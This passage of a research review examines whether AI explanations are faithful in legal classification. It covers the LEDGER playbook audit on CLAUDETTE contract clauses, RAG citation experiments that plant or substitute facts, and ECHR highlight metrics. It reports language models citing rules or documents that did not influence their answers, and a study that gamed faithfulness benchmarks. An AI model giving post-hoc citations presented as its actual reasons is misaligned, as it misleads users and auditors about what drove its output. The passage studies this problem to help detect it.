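LEDGER revises the playbook by checking how each rule performs on 480 training clauses. The frozen model labels these clauses twice, once with the policy prompt alone and once with the playbook. A clause counts as fixed if the playbook turns a wrong label into a right one, preserved if the label is right both times, broken if a right label becomes wrong, and missed if it is wrong both times.

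The frozen model also has to list the rules it applied to each clause. LEDGER credits each result to the rules cited and calculates three figures for every rule:

- accuracy = (fixed + preserved) / all predictions that cite the rule
- fix precision = fixed / (fixed + broken)
- net gain = fixed − broken

LEDGER locks a rule, leaving it unchanged in later rounds, if its accuracy and fix precision are both at least 80 percent, its net gain is positive, and it does not add more false alarms about sensitive topics than it removes. LEDGER prunes a rule if the frozen model never cites it, or if it has a negative net gain and doesn't reduce those false alarms, unless pruning it would leave a label in some section without any rule. For each remaining rule, the rule-writing model receives the clauses that the rule fixed, broke or missed, and rewrites the rule's conditions.

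Badhe and Tiwari publish a complete rule-by-rule record only for one of their other tests, which classified social media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Two of its ten rules show how the thresholds work:

| Rule | Fixed | Preserved | Broken | Missed | Accuracy | Fix precision | Net gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity used for emphasis is normal | 19 | 23 | 3 | 2 | 89.4% | 86.4% | +16 | Lock |
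| Severe slurs used with malice are hate speech | 3 | 93 | 2 | 19 | 82.1% | 60.0% | +1 | Repair |

The second rule looks accurate mainly because of 93 posts that the model had already labelled correctly without any rules. The rule corrected only three labels and made two correct ones wrong. LEDGER also requires high fix precision, to avoid locking a rule that merely appears with posts the model would label correctly anyway.

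### Results on unfair terms

The contract test used 350 CLAUDETTE clauses that had played no part in writing the rules. Here macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, out of 100:

| | Policy prompt alone | First draft of the playbook | Final playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 74.89 | 83.80 | 86.01 |
| Clauses labelled correctly | 263 | 292 | 300 |
| Errors fixed | – | 37 | 46 |
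| Errors introduced | – | 8 | 9 |
| Predictions that cite a rule | 0% | 95.4% | 88.0% |

The final playbook corrected 46 errors and introduced nine. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the published 95 percent confidence intervals for the two macro-F1 scores (70.09 to 79.42 and 82.07 to 89.65) do not overlap. Most of the improvement came from the playbook's first draft. One round of revision, in which LEDGER locked six rules and repaired five, added only eight correct labels.

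The gain came from fewer false alarms. The published scores imply that the frozen model wrongly flagged 74 of the 179 compliant clauses with the policy prompt alone and 33 with the final playbook. With the playbook, it also missed more unfair clauses, 16 of 171 instead of nine. A consumer organisation might accept the extra misses because its staff would read far fewer harmless clauses, but the playbook is slightly worse for a consumer who relies on the program to find every problem.

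Badhe and Tiwari tested LEDGER on clauses that were not typical of an ordinary contract. Almost half were unfair, compared with about a tenth in the full test set, and they chose compliant clauses that contained typical trigger words. LEDGER scored 86 at separating fair from unfair clauses. LegalBERT, trained on the task, has scored 81 to 83, but Badhe and Tiwari warn against comparing the scores directly because LegalBERT's come from the full test set.

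The model cited a rule for 308 of the 350 clauses and labelled the other 42 compliant by default. The published scores imply that it labelled about 162 clauses compliant in total, so roughly 120 of those labels came with a cited rule.

### Crediting the cited rule

The test shows that the playbook as a whole changes the predictions. At least 55 labels changed between the two runs, which used the same frozen model, policy prompt and clauses. This intervention on the entire knowledge base gives stronger evidence than the studies of CLAUDETTE's memory networks, because those studies compared separately trained models.

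The rule cited for a clause did not necessarily produce its label. A different rule could have fixed an error, as could several rules together or the general instructions at the top of the playbook, which tell the model what to check first.

The playbook was not necessary for most of the cited predictions. The model gave 254 clauses the same correct label with and without it. Only 42 predictions had no citation, so at least 212 of the 308 cited predictions, or 69 percent, had the same label when the model had no rules. In the hate speech record, 57 percent of the citations belong to preserved labels. A cited rule may still have produced the label when the playbook was in the prompt, even if the policy prompt would have produced the same label without it. But a user who took a citation to mean that the label would have been different without the rule would usually be wrong.

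The audit nevertheless credits every result to the cited rule. Badhe and Tiwari write the overall change in accuracy as the sum of the rules' net gains, divided by the number of clauses:

ΔAcc ≈ (1/|D|) Σₖ (fixedₖ − brokenₖ)

Here |D| is the number of clauses and the sum runs over all the rules. The formula is exact if the model cites exactly one rule wherever the playbook changes a result. However, an exact total is not evidence that the cited rules caused the changes. Suppose the playbook fixes ten clauses, five because of S1.C1 and five because of S1.C2, but the model cites S1.C1 for all ten. The total would still be correct, but the audit would record a net gain of 10 for S1.C1 and 0 for S1.C2 instead of 5 for each.

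Mistaken credit could lead LEDGER to lock a rule that does nothing or prune one that helps without being cited. The damage would be limited, because LEDGER accepts a revised playbook only if its overall score improves. This test does not protect the records of individual rules from mistaken credit, and Badhe and Tiwari recommend that lawyers and auditors consult those records when they review the rules.

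The paper accepts part of this criticism. It calls the citations "self-reported rule attribution rather than a formal proof of causal execution", because a language model reads the whole playbook at once instead of executing the rules one by one like a conventional program. It also reports that, in the training and validation audits, editing or pruning a rule mainly changed predictions on clauses for which the model had cited that rule. That would be good evidence that the citations are faithful, but the paper gives no figures for it in the main text or the appendices.

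The experiments in the appendix all change several rules at once. They compare complete playbooks, first drafts with later versions, and different limits on false alarms. The revision of the contract playbook, for instance, changed five rules. The comparisons with an unordered list of rules and with a list that the model rewrote from scratch each round cover only social media posts. On hate speech, the unordered list fixed 89 errors but introduced 96. The rewritten list, which had no citations, scored 67.10 compared with LEDGER's 68.35, so a playbook can work almost as well without rule-by-rule credit.

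Researchers could test single rules by removing each of the 11 in turn and running the frozen model on all 350 clauses, which would take only 3,850 short requests. If the citations are faithful, the labels that change should mostly be on clauses for which the model cited the removed rule. Removing S1.C2 might not change a label even if the model had relied on it, because the policy prompt also mentions unilateral termination. Researchers could therefore also reverse the label in a rule, for example by rewriting S1.C2 to classify such clauses as compliant, and check whether the predictions change to match.

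### Whether a model knows what it relied on

Under the instructions, the frozen model must list the rules "whose conditions directly determined your verdict", which assumes that it can identify them. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested a similar ability in eleven leading language models. They gave each model factual questions with a user's suggested answer and told it to state whether it had relied on the suggestion.

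They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as non-influential if at least three of the repeats matched the suggestion, or if the model had not originally given the suggested answer. Each model's score was the average of the share of influential suggestions it acknowledged and the share of non-influential ones it correctly left out. Random guessing would score 0.50, and the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

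Most of the models rarely acknowledged suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71 percent of such suggestions, but also 65 percent of those that had not changed its answer. LEDGER seems more likely to make the second kind of error, crediting material that had no influence, since it asks for rule identifiers on every clause and gets them 88 percent of the time. The frozen model cited playbook rules in at least 212 cases where the playbook left the label unchanged, which makes the playbook non-influential in those cases by Zhou and colleagues' standard.

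The scores may not carry over to rules that a model is told to apply, since those differ from a user's suggestions. Still, wording the request carefully does not seem to be enough. When Zhou and colleagues told an untrained model to name only information that had changed its answer, it scored 0.51. Training the models on the results of the removal test worked, raising the score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.49 to 0.86. Training on user suggestions alone made the models worse at reporting other kinds of influence, so a legal system would probably need training examples with rules. It would also need a model that its developers can retrain, whereas LEDGER keeps its model frozen.

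### Citations compared with slot weights

The memory network of Ruggeri and colleagues uses the slot weights shown to users in its calculation. A citation in LEDGER, by contrast, is text that the model writes. The prompt for every clause contains all 11 rules, so LEDGER retrieves nothing, and the citation doesn't control how much the model uses a rule.

The model writes a one-sentence explanation first, then the rule identifiers, and finally the label. Because language models generate text from left to right, the identifiers can affect the label. Once the model has written S1.C2, whose text contains the words "substantively unfair" in coded form, that label is the natural continuation. But the model may have determined the label before it wrote the identifiers, and selected a rule to match. The output would look the same in both cases.

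LEDGER also has something like the memory network's direct path, because the model reads the clause and the policy prompt as well as the playbook. Without the playbook, the model still labelled 263 of the 350 clauses correctly.

Researchers know less about whether LEDGER's citations are correct. Ruggeri and colleagues could compare their network's choices with the rationales that experts had linked to each clause, but Badhe and Tiwari check only the labels. This is a weak check because four of the rules lead to the same label. If the model cited the termination rule for a liability clause, the label would still be right, and the citation would count as a success for the termination rule in the audit. Badhe and Tiwari do not report how often the model cites S1.C1 for liability clauses and S1.C2 for termination clauses. Anyone with the model's outputs could count this, because the CLAUDETTE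 data already record the category of every unfair clause.

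## Experiments that test whether a cited text influenced the answer

LEDGER's model cites rules for its label, but it could have chosen the label first and matched a rule to it afterwards. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search system finds documents relevant to a question and a language model uses them to write an answer with citations. Their experiments can be adapted to stored rationales.

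### When a citation is faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Most evaluations test only for support.

Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned it in training and then found a document that supports it. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which one happened.

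Their definition is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's because it requires the cited text to be correct as well as influential. An incorrect rationale that influenced the label would be faithful only under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.

Because causal influence is hard to observe, Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions that any faithful citation should meet:

1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either give a different statement or arrive at the same one in another way, for example from another document or from memory.
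2. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

A citation could meet both conditions and still be unfaithful. The first condition is also hard to check from the output alone, because it allows the answer to stay the same if the model reached it another way. In that case, though, the model should stop citing the altered document.

### Reasons retrieved after the decision

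Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to support it. Wallat and colleagues call the resulting citations unfaithful "by design". A document found after the answer is fixed cannot have caused it, so deleting the document would not change the answer. The same applies if the model read some documents before answering but a separate, later search chooses the citations, although that search might return a document the model used by coincidence.

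The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content, and to submit it to a public database. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites an estimate that over 99.8 percent of these statements refer to a breach of the platform's own terms rather than to a law. Many contain little else. Aspromonte and colleagues therefore use language models to explain the statements with sections retrieved from the platform's terms. *Linking Transparency and Accountability* (Eßer and Spanakis, 2025) links TikTok's statements to the most relevant clause in its terms.

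A retrieved section can help a user appeal by showing which rule the platform could rely on. However, the platform made its decision without this search. If a moderator removed a post as spam and the search returns a section on scams, the explanation may be convincing but wrong about why the post was removed. The database also omits the post for privacy reasons, so the search has little information to use.

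Reasons that the same model gives after its decision are harder to interpret. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) shows a model a policy and a post, obtains its decision, and only then asks it for exact quotes from the policy that led to the decision. The model had read the policy before deciding, so the quoted rules may have influenced the decision, but it selected the quotes afterwards.

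*Context or Knowledge* (2026) suggests that models don't reread a document to report whether they used it. In one test, models read a document saying that the capital of France is Tokyo, answered "Tokyo" and reported that they had used the document. The researchers then removed the document or replaced it with an irrelevant fact, but kept the answer. The reports stayed the same in every case. Replacing the question often changed them, so the models may have inferred the source from how well the answer fitted the question.

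### Planting words in other documents

Wallat and colleagues tested their second condition on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They expected it to be more faithful than systems that add citations later. The questions came from a collection of 1,444 real user questions that Wikipedia can answer, and the model received the five best passages for each.

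The researchers took a phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different document. If that document was a random one, they added it to the five passages. Otherwise, they replaced the original version with the altered one. They then asked the question again. The phrase was usually only two to four tokens (words or parts of words) long, so it added no real evidence. If the model cited the altered document for that phrase, they treated this as a sign of post-rationalization.

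The model repeated the original phrase in 63 to 70 percent of cases. When the phrase was planted in a random document, the model cited that document in 116 of 936 cases, or 12 percent. It cited the document in 57 percent of cases when the document was relevant but previously uncited, and in 55 percent when the model had cited it for something else.

These results show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a document. They do not show that 57 percent of Command R+'s ordinary citations are unfaithful, although the paper's abstract suggests this. The experiment created conditions that made a misplaced citation likely. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so it may have cited the altered document alongside the one it had used.

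The experiment uses one model from 2024 and general-knowledge questions, and it tests only the second condition. It also assumes that the planted words did not change how the model reached its answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that checking this would require examining the model's internal states.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with four sets of questions. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could follow the planted words only by dropping its original citation. They also measured how often it cited the same passage for the same claim without the planted words, and subtracted this rate:

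| Where the researchers planted the words | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B, range over four sets |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% | 2.1–10.8% |
| A relevant passage that the answer had not cited | 57% | 2.9–14.8% |
| A passage that the answer had cited for something else | 55% | 10.6–19.7% |

The subtraction hardly affected these figures, but it matters a great deal if researchers count citations anywhere in the answer. By that count, Qwen2.5-7B cited 79 to 90 percent of the altered passages in the last row. It cited all of them without the planted words, because the researchers had chosen passages that the answer already cited.

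Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for information by rewarding correct answers. None of them cited more faithfully than the original by a detectable margin, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions.

In one of their examples, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary. The new citation is clearly poor, but the model may have taken the answer from the article about Ledger, rather than from memory, and cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also suggest that the model may have been following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered one contained the words of the claim.

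van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B, to see what makes it add a citation. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's representation of the answer itself was not among the most decisive factors.

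They also amplified by 20 percent the parts of the model that promote citation. This restored over 90 percent of missing citations and had a negligible effect on the answers. Whether the model cites a document can therefore be partly independent of how it finds the answer. Most of this evidence comes from simple factual questions with one document each.

### Changing a fact in the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested something closer to the first condition. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original, they counted the answer as coming from memory. They discarded most cases where the model gave both numbers or neither.

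For example, passages altered to date the first iPhone to 1967 led the model to answer 1967. But when the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages.

The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models to 13.3 percent for the largest, and was 15.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters gave citations for 89 to 100 percent of these answers, about as often as for answers from the passages. The citations for answers from memory could not support them, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage.

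These rates are not directly comparable with those from the planting experiments, because planting tests whether adding a few words changes the citation, while substitution tests whether changing a fact changes the answer.

The substitution results also depend on how researchers make the change. Abbas and colleagues at first forgot to edit the passages' titles, so a model could still read "2016" in a heading. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 percent. For the same model, moving a date by two to five years gave a rate of 4.6 percent, and moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3 percent. A model that rejects an absurd date may still have relied on the passage when the date was right.

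Larger models may also detect the manipulation. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer gave the false number but included a warning that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages.

A model can still follow its sources when it can answer without them. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages in 220 cases. When given the altered passages, it followed them in 191 of those cases.

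Abbas and colleagues then tested whether methods that need less computation could identify which answers came from the model's memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a standard check of whether the cited passage supports the answer scored 0.532 for Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute this low score to models citing passages that agree with their answers, but here the altered passages contradicted the answers. The checking model evidently failed to detect wrong dates that a simple search for the number would have caught.

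Deleting one passage at a time and measuring how far the answer's probability fell did little better, with scores between 0.541 and 0.667. If several passages contain the same fact, or the model also learned it in training, deleting one passage makes little difference even if the model used that passage. Substitution avoids this problem by changing every copy of the fact at once.

### Legal questions and current models

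Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, compared the answers and citations of four models, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6 Flash, on 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar examination. The models received no legal texts, and the prompt asked for reasoning but not citations. In criminal law, 24 to 42 percent of responses gave the correct answer without citing the provision that governs it. Another 15 to 22 percent cited the right provision but gave the wrong answer.

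Liao then added a sentence to the civil-law prompts allowing the models to leave out an article number if they were unsure of it. For three of the models, the share of responses with an article citation fell from 71–90 percent to about 5 percent, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Qwen3.6 Flash also cited less often, and its accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Writing out the citation was therefore largely unnecessary for reaching the answer. The models could still have relied on a provision without naming it, and Liao makes no claim about their internal reasoning.

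Some evaluations of newer models use "faithfulness" to mean whether the cited text supports the answer, rather than whether it influenced the answer. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored only 0.417 for this kind of citation faithfulness on scientific questions. The paper interprets the score as low reliance on the cited documents, but a model could rely heavily on a document and misread it, or ignore a document that happens to agree with its answer.

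Abbas and colleagues limited their study to open models because their detection methods need the probabilities of individual words. The substitution test needs only the answers, so researchers could also run it on closed models. In legal experiments, they could replace a provision with an amended version and check whether the answer and the citation change to match. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) describes earlier work in which leading models failed to account for new provisions and relied on outdated law from their training. A real amendment would also be a more plausible edit than an invented rule.

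### Applying the tests to stored rationales

The planting test does not transfer well to CLAUDETTE's memory networks. Adding words from a clause to an unrelated rationale would probably raise that rationale's slot weight, but it would also increase the rationale's share of the summary passed to the classifier, so the displayed weight would still be correct. Whether the summary affects the label remains unknown, and finding out requires changing the rationales and observing the output.

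Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, remove each retrieved document in turn and record whether the answer or its citations change. They classify each document as cited and influential, cited but not influential, influential but uncited, or neither. The same categories apply to rationales. A system misleads its user when it displays a rationale that had no effect or omits an influential one.

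Faizan and Alharthi's measure of influence is less suitable. It compares the wording of the answers produced with and without a document, so a harmless rewording counts as influence. The threshold is usually the median score for each question, which labels about half the documents influential however small their effects are. They also ran the removals only on selected examples, not on all 7,405 questions in their main evaluation. For a clause classifier, influence can be measured more simply as the change in its output, which is a number between 0 and 1.

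Researchers can intervene on a knowledge base in at least four ways. The table assumes that the system has labelled a clause unfair and displayed a rationale:

| Intervention | Evidence for faithfulness | Evidence against | Main pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the displayed rationale | The output falls more than after deleting a rationale that was not displayed | The output barely changes, even after deleting all rationales with the same meaning | Another rationale gives the same reason |
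| Replace it with an irrelevant sentence | The output falls and the system stops displaying that entry | The output stays the same, or the system still cites the entry | The new sentence has an effect of its own |
| Reverse its meaning | The label changes to match | The label stays the same and the system still cites the entry | The model rejects the new rule or cannot represent the difference |
| Shuffle the rationales | Many labels change | Almost no labels change | The rationales are too similar for the shuffle to matter |

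Deletion is the simplest to interpret in the later CLAUDETTE network, because the sigmoid calculates each slot weight separately. Deleting rationale *k* removes its contribution from the summary and leaves the other weights unchanged:

c′ = c − wₖmₖ

When a rationale with weight wₖ is deleted, softmax divides each remaining weight by 1 − wₖ so that they add up to 1 again. If wₖ is 0.8, the other weights become five times as large. The change in the output therefore reflects both the loss of one rationale and the increased influence of the rest.

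Overlapping rationales can hide each other's effect on the label. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a clause contributes −1 to the logit, and the rationales about economic loss and broad categories of loss contribute 2 each. The logit is 3 and the output is 0.95. Deleting either rationale lowers the output to 0.73, so the label remains "unfair". Deleting both lowers it to 0.27, and the label changes to "fair". Someone who deleted one rationale and looked only at the label would wrongly conclude that the network had not relied on it.

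Replacing a rationale keeps the number of entries the same, which helps with language models that might react to a missing rule. The replacement should be similar to the original in length and style. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) does this in medicine by comparing altered evidence with random sentences from trial reports of about the same total length. If a memory network was trained only on reasons for unfairness, even a neutral sentence about the service would differ from its training data and could have an unpredictable effect. Trying several replacements would show whether the result depends on one odd sentence.

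Reversing a rationale's meaning tests whether that meaning affects the label. For example, "The provider may terminate without notice" could become "The provider must give notice before terminating". The older CLAUDETTE networks might represent the two sentences almost identically, because they average word embeddings. An unchanged label would then show that the sentence's meaning had not determined the label, although the stored entry might still have influenced it. These networks were also trained without rationales for fairness, so they could not have learned that matching one should lower the output.

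A language model can represent the reversal but may not follow it in its answer, as happened with some models given false dates. The wording of the edit also matters. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that expanding a false statement into a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false answer in all 31 models tested, with a median increase of 0.19.

A moderate change would avoid some of this resistance. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) describes a test that gives a content moderation model no policy, a permissive one or a strict one. A similar test for contracts could use two versions of a rule, one requiring seven days' notice and the other thirty. A clause that promises fourteen days should be fair under the first version and unfair under the second. If the model labels it correctly under both, it has almost certainly used the rule.

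In a memory network, shuffling the order of the entries has no effect, because the summary is a sum and each text keeps its own weight. Researchers would instead have to calculate the weights from the original texts and then apply them to the wrong embeddings, for example by applying the no-notice rationale's weight to the embedding of the rationale about dormant accounts. If almost no labels change, the network does not depend on which rationales it selects. But if the network gives all the rationales similar weights, the shuffle hardly alters the summary and reveals little.

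Shuffling also tests the knowledge base as a whole, so it cannot show that a particular displayed rationale influenced the answer. It can still expose a serious problem, which is that a model's performance may not depend on the content of its knowledge base. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) reports drastically changing the meaning of networks of stored facts without reducing the performance of models that used them. Randomly sampling CLAUDETTE's rationales gave a similar result.

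Each intervention also needs a comparison with an edit that preserves meaning. In one case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a DeepSeek model judged an AI agent's conduct safe in three runs under the original policy, but unsafe under two rewordings with the same meaning. Researchers who reverse a rationale should therefore also paraphrase it. If the paraphrase changes as many labels as the reversal, the test has measured only sensitivity to wording.

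## Human rights cases: highlighted passages judged by metrics and by lawyers

The European Court of Human Rights decides complaints that a state has violated someone's rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. Researchers have trained many classifiers to read the facts of a case and predict whether the court found a violation. These classifiers have no knowledge base of legal reasons. Researchers instead explain the predictions with highlights, which are passages from the facts themselves, and test the highlights with standard measures of faithfulness. (Their papers call these passages "rationales".)

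Calling this task "prediction" is an overstatement, because the wording of the facts may already reflect the outcome. Court staff draft the facts while the case is under way and finalise them only once the court has decided.

### The word "represented"

In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that classifiers for these cases relied on words with no legal bearing. In one widely used dataset, the word "represented" appeared in 68 percent of the training cases labelled as non-violations but only 17 percent of those labelled as violations. Most of the supposed non-violations were applications that the court had rejected as inadmissible, for example because they came too late. The facts in those cases nearly always open with a standard statement of the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation.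 In other cases, this information is in a separate section that the dataset leaves out. When the researchers inserted "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation, the predicted label flipped.

Paragraph numbers also indicated the outcome, because the facts of inadmissible cases start at lower numbers. One classifier's macro-F1 fell from 81 to 51 out of 100 when the researchers removed the numbers from the test cases.

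A human rights expert marked the paragraphs that pointed to a violation in 25 test cases. Only 30 percent of the paragraphs that most influenced the classifier were ones the expert had marked, compared with 28 percent of paragraphs picked at random. The researchers then removed the paragraph numbers and trained the classifier to ignore the length of the text, the country involved and a list of misleading words. These steps raised the share to 34 percent and barely changed the classifier's F1 score.

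### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures of faithfulness that have become standard. Both compare the model's output for the full text with its output for part of it. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label for the full text *x*, and let *r* be the highlight:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

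sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a 0.90 probability of a violation for a case about a years-long lawsuit, and the highlighted passage describes repeated adjournments. If the probability falls to 0.60 without the passage, comprehensiveness is 0.30. A high value suggests that the prediction depended on the passage. If the probability is 0.85 with the passage alone, sufficiency is 0.05, and a value this low suggests that the passage was almost enough for the prediction.

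DeYoung and colleagues regard how to measure faithfulness as an open question, and later work has found problems with both metrics. One problem is that a text with passages cut out differs from the texts the model learned from. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this by adding a component that recognised cut-up film reviews and output whatever probabilities would improve the scores. The model's predictions and highlights for whole reviews generally stayed the same, but comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for highlights based on attention weights. Even random highlights reached 0.65, more than any method scored without the added component.

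The problem can also affect a model that nobody has tampered with. If its confidence drops when a passage is removed, the passage may have mattered, or the model may handle incomplete texts badly.

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) found that sufficiency also reflects the influence of the text around the highlight. In their example, a model was more confident that a film review was positive when given only "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the whole sentence. They conclude that sufficiency is only a relative measure, so it can rank highlighting methods, but no particular score shows that an explanation is faithful.

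### Highlights that lawyers could not use

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, evaluated highlighted passages with both metrics and legal experts. Only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations in an older dataset were labelled correctly, so they first built a cleaner one. Their experiments used 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. LegalBERT, trained on these cases, reached an F1 of 0.77.

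They focused on two highlighting methods. MaRC searches for short, connected passages that preserve the prediction on their own and weaken it when removed. ISR scores the words of each case in seven simpler ways and keeps the highlights that change the output most when hidden. The seven include attention weights, random scores and LIME, which approximates the classifier's behaviour around a single text with a simpler model.

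Namazov and colleagues reversed sufficiency so that higher is better, and scaled both metrics against the output for a blank document. If a blank document got 0.50 in the example about adjournments, the scaled sufficiency would be (0.85 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 0.88. The scaled comprehensiveness would be 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. They also measured how well the classifier predicted the court's decisions from the highlights alone and from the text without them:

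| Method | Scaled sufficiency | Scaled comprehensiveness | F1 from highlights alone | F1 without highlights (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC scored best on both faithfulness metrics, but it selects its highlights by almost the same criteria. ISR has a similar advantage on comprehensiveness.

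The faithfulness scores did not correspond to classification performance. Highlights based on attention weights were hardly more sufficient than random ones, yet the classifier's F1 was 0.73 when it was given only those highlights, close to its F1 on the full text. This is possible because F1 depends only on the final label. If the predicted probability of a violation falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the sufficiency score worsens but the label stays the same.

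In another test, Namazov and colleagues removed the words each method rated most important and retrained the classifier. Attention weights did best, and ISR did better than MaRC. They acknowledge that the automatic measures give conflicting results about which of their two main methods is better.

Four legal experts wrote the guidelines for the human evaluation, revising them over 12 trial decisions. In the main study, Expert A marked the passages that supported the outcome in ten cases, knowing that the court had found a violation in each. Five cases concerned the right to a fair trial (Article 6) and five private and family life (Article 8). Expert B then judged 30 sets of highlights, one each from Expert A, MaRC and ISR for every case. Expert B saw only the highlights and decided whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to infer one.

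ISR's highlights failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", and some cut off a key fact mid-sentence. Expert A chose whole paragraphs or long continuous passages that kept the events in order. These were easier to follow even though they totaled only 3,959 tokens, compared with 5,183 for MaRC's highlights.

These results depend on one person's judgment of ten cases. Expert B could probably also tell which highlights came from a person, because the printed examples from the two methods are in lower case with spaces around the punctuation. An earlier round, judged by the expert team, offers broader support. The majority found that only 21 of 329 individual highlights from MaRC and ISR in five other cases supported the outcome. The experts' agreement was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR, where 1 is perfect agreement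 and 0 is chance.

The experts assessed whether the highlights were plausible, not whether they were faithful. A highlight that makes no legal sense may still accurately show what the classifier used. In *Malayevy v. Russia*, a case about a flat in Moscow, ISR produced 25 fragments that Expert B dismissed as "random words", but 14 of them contain a paragraph number, as in "in moscow . 9 . on 10". Santosh and colleagues found that an earlier classifier relied on paragraph numbers, so this one may do so too. However, ISR's sufficiency was barely above random, so it may have failed to find what mattered to the classifier. Deleting the numbers from the input and checking whether the predictions change would help to show whether the classifier relies on them.

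### Fairness and faithfulness

An auditor might hope that a model with more faithful explanations is also fairer. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, tested whether the two change together. They trained LegalBERT on a collection of 11,000 human rights cases to predict which of ten articles applied to each case. (The paper describes the labels as alleged violations, but their frequencies match those that Santosh and colleagues give for violations the court found.)

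They compared the standard model with a version meant to rely less on stereotypes. Its training added a penalty that pushed apart the embeddings of opposites such as "honest" and "deceptive" or "capable" and "incapable". They trained each version five times from different random starting points. To measure fairness, they compared how often the model predicted a violation in cases with and without certain words about gender or ethnicity.

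For faithfulness, they used SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by hiding many combinations of words. They kept the 1, 5 or 10 percent of tokens with the highest scores and masked the rest. Here, lower sufficiency is better:

| Measure | Standard model | Model with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Gap in predictions, gender | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Gap in predictions, ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 |
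| Sufficiency, top 1% of tokens | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| Sufficiency, top 5% of tokens | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| Sufficiency, top 10% of tokens | 0.128 | 0.180 |

The penalty had no consistent effect on fairness and little effect on F1, but it made sufficiency worse in all five runs. Pairing the words at random instead of with their opposites had much the same effect, so the worse sufficiency did not depend on the stereotypes. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that auditors must measure fairness directly, because they could not tell from a change in the explanations whether fairness had changed.

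The fairness measure is rough, since 931 of the 1,000 test cases contained one of the gender words. The sufficiency scores are also strange, because keeping ten times as many tokens made almost no difference for the standard model and made the score worse for the model with the penalty. The metric may therefore mostly reflect how each model reacts to a document that is at least 90 percent masked. El Kacemi and colleagues accept that masking may make the probabilities unreliable.

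### Complaints that the court rejected

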